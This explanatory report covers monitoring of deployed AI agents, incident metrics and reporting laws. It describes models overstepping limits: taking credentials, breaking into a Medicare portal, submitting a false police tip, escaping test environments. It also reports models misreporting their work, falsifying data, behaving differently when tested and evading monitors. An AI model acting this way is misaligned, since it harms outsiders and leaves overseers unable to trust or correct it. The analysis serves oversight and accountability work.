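A rollback replaces a faulty model but doesn't undo what it has already done. This matters most for agents, which can send messages, edit files and use websites. Suppose the benefits agency lets its chatbot update household records, file claims and write to landlords for proof of rent. A faulty version writes to 40 landlords to say that their tenants' housing support has ended. The agency restores the old version within ten minutes, but the landlords still have the letters, and some may begin evictions.

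The landlords never used the chatbot, so they can't press a thumbs-down button or report a conversation. The tenants may not know that the letters exist. User complaints, which exposed the faults in Gemini, Claude and Grok, are therefore a much weaker safeguard for agents.

Harm can also come from a series of steps that are each acceptable. Suppose a resident asks the chatbot to replace her old claim with a new one. The agent withdraws the old claim, which the rules allow, then finds that a document is missing and stops, as the rules require. She now has no claim. A monitor that checked one step at a time would find nothing wrong, so the agency has to judge the whole task.

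### Six metrics for agents

| Metric | How to calculate it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions | Tasks with at least one action that nobody permitted, divided by tasks in which the agent could act | Vague permissions |
| Severity | The number of those tasks at each level of harm | Scales that consider only the user |
| Reversibility | The share of harmful actions that the team can fully undo | People who acted before the correction |
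| Honesty of the final report | Tasks whose final message hides or misstates a problem, divided by tasks that had a problem | Problems that nobody checked for |
| Time to detection | From the action until the developer or operator knows of it | Incidents that nobody has found |
| Time until affected people are told | From the action until those people hear of it | Notices that nobody reads |

OpenAI's severity scale for agents runs from 0 to 4. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, one that conflicts with what people intended. This scale suits a coding assistant, whose mistakes mostly hurt the person who gave it the task. It works less well when someone else is harmed.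 A landlord might not object if his agent sent a tenant a false eviction notice, so the benefits agency should also ask how strongly the affected person would object.

The honesty metric leaves out tasks that had no problem, because including them can hide a decline in honesty. Suppose one version of the agent fails at 2% of tasks and hides half of those failures, while the next fails at 1% and hides 80%. Misleading reports fall from 1% of all tasks to 0.8%, even though the agency is much less likely to hear about a failure when the second version has one.

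The agency can improve reversibility by delaying actions that it can't take back. If it holds every letter for 24 hours and discovers a fault 30 hours after it starts, only the letters from the first six hours have gone out, which is 20% of the faulty letters if the system writes them at a steady rate. The delay slows every resident's claim a little, so it is worth it for a letter to a landlord but probably not for an appointment reminder.

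### OpenAI's checks on GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it began monitoring all public use in which the model operates tools. The monitor reads the model's actions together with its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Transformer, an AI news site, quoted OpenAI's warning that the monitor may miss misbehaviour and that harm can occur before it intervenes.

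Before the launch, OpenAI ran a Deployment Simulation on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. It gave the same tasks to Astra and to an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at severity 3 or above | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Tasks flagged at severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Tasks in which the model's reasoning showed awareness of a test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

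The difference of 39 severe flags is almost four times its standard error of about √(73 + 34) = 10.3, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Neither model received a flag at severity 4. In one of Astra's severe cases, a user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a service's secret key and used the key to read Slack messages. Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials. OpenAI cautions that the simulation is a better guide to risks inside the company than to public use.

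OpenAI also tested the models in realistic office software, with ambiguous instructions that made mistakes easy. Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak, in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. With a policy on when to ask for the user's approval, the rates fell to 8.0% for Sol and 3.0% for Astra. Such a policy protects the user better than it protects outsiders, because a user can approve an action that harms somebody else.

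Astra's final reports were also more honest than Sol's. In a coding test at the highest reasoning setting, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. In another test, which took away the search tool, Sol was ten times as likely as Astra to leave out that it couldn't search.

OpenAI acknowledged that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra writes shorter reasoning, often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs, and has more control over what it writes. Monitors given the model's actions as well as its reasoning did much better than those given only its reasoning. Even so, when OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out sabotage and hide it, the company's live monitoring system did not always treat the case as urgent.

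This weakness affects the comparison of flags, because OpenAI judged misbehaviour in the simulation from the models' reasoning. Suppose the monitor catches 80% of Sol's severe actions and raises no false flags. Sol's 73 flags then represent about 91 actions. Astra's 34 flags would represent about as many if the monitor caught only 37% of its severe actions. Astra's advantage would disappear if the monitor were slightly less than half as sensitive to its misbehaviour as to Sol's. To rule this out, OpenAI could have people check a large sample of unflagged tasks from both models, looking at what each model did instead of its written reasoning.

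### Why outsiders doubted the results

Some of Astra's scores seemed too good. In one test, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and planted a forbidden shortcut nearby. Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, said he did not find such drops to almost zero encouraging. Transformer reported that he thought they suggested OpenAI had covered up specific problems without removing the motives behind them.

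OpenAI partly answered this objection when it revised its system card on 9 September, six days after the launch. It said that it had not built training tasks to imitate this test, though it had penalised cheating elsewhere in training. It also conceded that a rate of zero on one test doesn't show that Astra would respect every limit in real use. Better evidence comes from a test that OpenAI built after Astra's training had ended, in which the models encountered access warnings while doing office work. Sol tried to get around the warnings in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. A large but incomplete improvement on an unfamiliar test is harder to explain as a patch for one known problem.

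Astra may also behave well only when it suspects a test. Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being tested in 41–51% of samples, depending on the reasoning setting. Apollo had only three days and concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

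When OpenAI left out the tasks in its own simulation where either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. This helps, but it misses any suspicions the models didn't write down, and Astra writes down less than Sol.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, simulated difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra went outside the exercise and acted maliciously in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out using the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. That cut the rate by about 97%, but the remaining 0.4% would still mean 40 cases in 10,000 tasks. Astra often suspected that the exercise was simulated, so it might have acted differently on the real internet. The institute was reluctant to rely on that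 possibility because other companies' models had caused earlier incidents after wrongly describing real surroundings as simulated.

OpenAI regards the model's alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an extra layer. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, promised at the launch to withhold further scaling if the company's ability to monitor alignment fell below a certain level. Transformer objected that nobody outside the company knew what that level was. Without a published limit, outsiders can't tell whether the ability to monitor alignment is a blocking metric or one OpenAI only watches.

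### Two incidents that nobody noticed for weeks

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. A month later, Claude sent a false murder tip to the police in Philadelphia. Both happened in testing or training, as did an earlier break-in by Claude:

| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia police form | Break-in during a hacking test |
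|---|---|---|---|
| Model | An internal OpenAI model | Claude Haiku 4.5 | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Setting | Internal training and evaluation | Internal evaluation | A partner's evaluation |
| Date of the action | 19 June | 18 July | January |
| Developer found it | By 12 August (54 days) | 28 September (72 days) | August (about 7 months) |
| Affected organisation told | 10 September (83 days) | 7 October (81 days) | By 9 September |

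OpenAI had asked its agent to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to the Australian parliament, the agent first failed to get non-public data from a government institute. It then broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or deleted anything.

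OpenAI documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs, but took another 29 days to report it, in an email to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia opened the email the next day, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company said it wanted to finish its investigation first. OpenAI has since apologised and accepted that it should have shared early findings sooner, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

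Detection took most of the 83 days, but the last 29 are harder to excuse because OpenAI knew about a flaw that somebody else could have exploited, and Services Australia did not. A short warning naming the affected page would have let the agency start repairs while OpenAI continued to investigate.

In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic had told Claude to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page had a form for information about an unsolved murder. Claude filled it in, claiming to remember someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports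 that Anthropic had discovered it in its own test logs nine days earlier.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the instructions, which banned logins, purchases and anything destructive but did not rule out submitting forms. A monitor that looked for unauthorised actions by comparing each action with a list of banned ones could have missed the tip. The agency should therefore also count actions that the affected person would obviously have refused.

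Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases as having minimal real-world impact. That seems fair, but the impact here was small largely because a spam filter stopped the tip. Otherwise, detectives might have wasted time on it, and the victim's family might have hoped for news. A severity score should record what an action could easily have caused as well as what it did cause.

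Neither incident shows how often customers' agents do such things. The OpenAI model lacked the safeguards of the company's public products, and Anthropic was running its model on random websites, which few customers would do. A company should report incidents from training, testing, internal use and public use separately, with the number of tasks for each. Incidents in testing still belong in the public record, because Services Australia had no more chance to consent than if a customer had sent the agent.

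### A sample can't find every victim

Anthropic had been checking some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says it generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. A random sample is useful for estimating how often something happens, but not for finding everyone who needs to be told. If a company reviews a random 5% of its records, it has a 95% chance of missing an affected organisation that appears in only one of them.

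Searching all the records is also hard. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 records from hacking tests, which found three break-ins. That search missed some tests with internet access, including one that contained the January break-in. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed any. This second search found the same four break-ins and nothing else as serious.

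One search found three break-ins in 141,000 records, or 1 in 47,000, while the other found four in 481 million, or 1 in 120 million. The first rate is closer to the risk that matters, because a model with no internet access cannot break into an outsider's computer. But it applies only to hacking tests without the usual safeguards.

### Stopping an action before it happens

Anthropic has since built a classifier to detect unexpected internet access and attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks such actions before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. The benefits agency could use a similar monitor, but many of its alarms would again be false because unauthorised actions are rare. Suppose the agency's agent takes 1 million actions a week, of which 100 are unauthorised. A monitor that catches 90% of these and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the others would stop 90 unauthorised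 actions and about 1,000 authorised ones, including some on urgent claims.

The agency could instead block only actions that are hard to undo. If there are 50,000 of those, including 60 unauthorised ones, the same monitor would stop 54 unauthorised actions and only about 50 authorised ones. It would let through 46 unauthorised actions, but the agency could reverse 40 of them if it checked its records promptly.

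On 9 October Anthropic went further and announced that it had switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Its condition for restoring access, quoted in Bot Mutiny, is that its monitoring must "reliably catch behaviors like these". Switching off access protects outsiders from the tests but makes the tests less realistic. If a model is never tested on real websites before its release, a fault may first cause harm when a customer's agent contacts a stranger's website. Anthropic could reduce that risk by testing first on copies of websites and then on a few real ones whose owners have agreed to take part and know whom to call if something goes wrong.

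## What do laws require after launch, and who checks?

OpenAI and Anthropic largely decided for themselves how soon to tell the victims of their agents' break-ins. Laws in Europe and the United States now set deadlines for some reports of this kind, but they cover fewer incidents than their length suggests, and the EU has postponed its broadest duties. These are the main rules as of early December 2026:

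| Rule | Who must act | Status | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Law, but the high-risk rules start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Reports within 2, 10 or 15 days |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Law, in force | Reports "without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice | Developers that signed it | Voluntary way to meet Article 55 | First reports within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
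| US change control plans | Makers of medical devices that choose to have one | Binding once authorised | Set by each plan |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Law, in force | Reports within 15 days, or 24 hours |
| White House accord | Six companies | Promise | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026 |

### Europe's delayed duties

The AI Act puts most of these duties on the "provider", the organisation that builds a system, or has it built, and puts it into service under its own name. If the benefits agency were in the EU, it would be the provider of its chatbot, even though it licenses the model.

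Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to monitor it after launch by collecting, documenting and analysing data on its performance throughout its lifetime (Springlex's copy of the law, *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan*, 2024). The provider must also write a monitoring plan and keep it with the technical documentation. The provider chooses the metrics. The European Commission was going to require a standard template for the plan, but an amendment in July 2026 replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Providers can therefore fit their plans to their products, but outsiders will find the plans harder to compare.

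Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, which are deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the report is due no later than 2 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 days for a death and 15 days for the rest. A provider may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault.

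The article also requires a provider to tell the authorities before it alters the system during its investigation in a way that could hide the cause. A team that rolls back a faulty version should therefore save an exact copy of it, along with its prompt, index and logs.

Wrongly discouraging a resident might not count as a serious incident. She may lose months of housing support, but the definition doesn't clearly include lost income. If the chatbot discouraged speakers of a minority language more often than other residents, the agency might have to report this as a breach of their fundamental rights.

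None of this has much effect yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which made the July amendments, keeps 2 August 2026 as the start date for Articles 72 and 73 but delays the rules that define "high-risk". Until those rules apply, the two articles cover almost no systems. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use, such as deciding who qualifies for public benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The regulation attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities.

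A system already in use on those dates is exempt from the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. This gives companies a reason not to repair old systems that need it. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. A model that decides who qualifies for benefits would clearly be high-risk, while a chatbot that only explains the benefit rules might not be.

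One new duty did start on time. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers general image tools if such images are a foreseeable result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. According to the regulation's preamble, those safeguards include correcting misuse that the provider observes or others report. A company that responded to complaints as slowly as xAI did over Grok would now risk breaking European law.

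### Reports about general-purpose models

Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the most capable ones, must already track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for AI. Signatories to the 2025 code of practice, which details how to meet these duties, promise to monitor their models after release and to give independent evaluators access to them. Their first report on an incident is due within 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm.

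The code also requires each company to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking its risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets these roles and the resources that go with them. This requirement is similar to the rule suggested earlier that a named person should have the authority to act on rollbacks.

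OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the law required a report in that case but may not require one in future cases. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had, where these affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission's request for the number of incidents suggests that it couldn't work out the total from the incident reports it had received.

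When one company makes both the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the July regulation lets the AI Office order access to the system, inspect offices, appoint outside auditors and make the company keep records. If the company refuses, the Office can fine it for each day of delay. It is unclear whether the Office has the staff to use these powers. In an open letter that Uuk describes, several European organisations complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and urge the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

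### Medical updates approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more precise rule for updates. A maker normally needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has let makers submit a predetermined change control plan instead. Under FDA guidance, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

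Suppose a program flags possible bleeding in brain scans, and its maker wants it to work with a new scanner. The plan allows retraining on images from new scanners, as long as the program still looks only for bleeding in adults. The retrained model must then pass a test on 500 unfamiliar scans with confirmed bleeding. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate must be at least 90%.

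The new model detects 466 of the 500, or 93.2%. The standard error is √(0.932 × 0.068 / 500), about 1.1 percentage points, so the interval starts at 91.0% and the update passes. If the model had detected 460, the interval would have started at 89.6%, and the maker could not have released the update.

The plan in this example also sets a stopping rule. Hospitals check the first 200 confirmed bleeds on the new scanner, and if the program has missed more than 22, the maker switches it off for that scanner. An update that works as well as it did in the test would trigger this rule about 1% of the time, and one that misses twice as many bleeds would trigger it about 83% of the time. If the maker later wants the program to detect tumours too, it needs a new authorisation, because the plan doesn't cover tumours.

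A change control plan is a set of blocking metrics with legal force. The maker can't lower the limit after seeing a disappointing result, as OpenAI could have done with its own launch criteria. But a plan is optional, and it offers little protection if its tests are poor.

There is little evidence on how often anyone monitors medical AI after approval. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined the public summaries of 692 devices and found that only 9% included a prospective study for surveillance after release. The share of devices that are monitored may be higher, since makers and hospitals can monitor a device without mentioning it in a document written for its approval.

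Makers must also report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. Babic and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found that a handful of AI devices accounted for nearly all such reports. The other devices may be very safe, or their errors may be going unnoticed. For example, a doctor who overlooks the same bleed as the program would not know there was an error to report.

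### California's short list of incidents

California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines by the amount of computing power used in training. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* quotes the four kinds of incident that count:

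- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

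The last item is unusual because it covers a warning sign before anyone is hurt, whereas the EU's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm. The rest of the list is very narrow. The Medicare break-in and the false murder tip don't appear to meet the definition, because neither caused any known deaths or injuries and the published accounts don't describe either agent deceiving its developer. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition, so it has the same gap.

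### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general). They agreed to internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight, which *AISN #83* describes as voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) also reports January dates for board reviews. The companies will therefore hire their auditors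 about a month before the standards are due, so they and the auditors may have to define a good result in their first contracts.

A company that misses these dates breaks a promise to the president, which isn't illegal but may hurt the company in other ways. Basu (2026) summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

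The companies will also choose their own auditors. Meta proposed and pays the firm that checks its housing adverts, but a court settlement set the targets and the government had to agree to the choice of firm. An auditor under the accord would be more credible if the company couldn't dismiss it for an unwelcome finding, and if it could examine original records instead of the company's summaries.

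### What a good record would contain

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* goes further than these laws in describing what monitoring should involve. Its guidelines follow five principles: monitoring should continue for as long as the system is in use, keep false alarms and missed cases within stated limits, let investigators trace what happened, record who was affected, and protect privacy.

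To make the benefits chatbot's answers traceable, the agency would store each one with the model version, settings and rulebook passages used, in logs that reveal any tampering. It would recalibrate its alarms after each major update. It could group duplicate alarms to reduce its staff's workload, but could never suppress an alarm about a severe harm. When residents were harmed, it would record how many, for how long and how badly.

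The paper also recommends a target for the average time to detection and consequences for missing it, such as an external audit. Better monitoring can raise that average by uncovering old faults, so the agency could leave faults found by a new search out of the target and publish them separately.

Companies' public commitments are uneven. In the paper's survey of 11 developers' safety frameworks, six developers clearly described channels for reporting problems, and about half had a dedicated process for responding to incidents. Only two developers clearly described ways to trace outputs or monitor products that other companies build on their models. The survey covers only published documents, so some companies may do more than those documents describe.

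Several of the paper's open problems affect the incident counts that these laws will produce. There is no agreed rule on whether to count near misses, or on whether a fault that recurs in a thousand conversations is one incident or a thousand. Reporting every near miss would reveal more dangers early, but could give a small regulator more reports than it can handle. According to the paper, the Commission's draft template mainly covers harm to users, while a framework from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, also covers harm to other people. A form that covers only users would leave out the landlords who received false letters from the benefits agency's agent.

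### Access to the data

An independent audit of prevalence figures, as proposed earlier for OpenAI, requires access to users' conversations. Companies object to sharing these conversations because of privacy and trade secrets, and the two objections deserve different answers.

Protecting trade secrets during an audit is the easier problem. An auditor can sign a confidentiality agreement, work on the company's computers and publish only rates, error margins and sample sizes. Checking how often a chatbot encourages self-harm rarely requires access to the model's weights or training methods. The company may still fear that a published rate will embarrass it, but embarrassment doesn't make the rate a trade secret.

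Privacy is harder because the conversations contain other people's secrets, and a leak can't be undone. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* acknowledges that its principles conflict here, since detailed logs help an investigator but also increase the damage from a leak. Removing names isn't enough, because attackers can sometimes identify people from what remains. Reviewers should therefore work inside the company, with a record kept of everything they open.

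European law now makes it easier for the benefits agency to measure bias but complicates outside checks. The July regulation allows providers and deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data won't do. The agency might use this permission to compare error rates between groups without guessing anyone's ethnicity from a surname. But the permission applies only if no other party gets access to the data and the agency deletes them once it has corrected the bias. An outside auditor therefore couldn't easily rely on it to repeat the comparison. The auditor could write the analysis for the agency's staff to run, but would have to trust that they used the right data.

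### Does a duty to report discourage looking?

A deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident can speed up reporting but not discovery. If a 15-day limit had applied to the Medicare break-in, and the report had gone straight to the victim, the wait would have fallen only from 83 days to 69. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic told the police nine days after finding the false tip, so the same limit would not have sped up the report.

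Such a deadline may also make it safer for a company not to look. Suppose a search of old records costs 1 unit and has a 20% chance of finding a reportable incident, and that reporting one costs the company 10 units in legal work and bad publicity. The expected cost of searching is 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3. If the company doesn't search, outsiders discover the incident with probability d, and the company then pays the 10 units plus a penalty F for having missed it. Searching is cheaper if

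3 < 0.2 × d × (10 + F).

F has to exceed 50 units if outsiders would find a quarter of such incidents, but only 10 if they would find three-quarters. Penalties for failing to look therefore work much better when complaints channels, researchers and whistleblowers are likely to expose what a company missed. Outsiders do find many incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

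The calculation leaves out a company's own reasons to search, such as preventing a worse incident later, which can be strong. OpenAI and Anthropic both searched enormous numbers of old records in 2026 and disclosed embarrassing results. But they did so after the Hugging Face break-in had put them under intense scrutiny, so their searches don't show what a company would do without it.

Lawmakers can also reduce the legal risk of reporting. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission doesn't treat a report about a general-purpose model as an admission of wrongdoing. Article 72 more directly requires providers to collect data actively, so a provider that avoids looking for incidents breaks the law even if nobody finds one. For high-risk systems, that requirement will have little force until December 2027 at the earliest.
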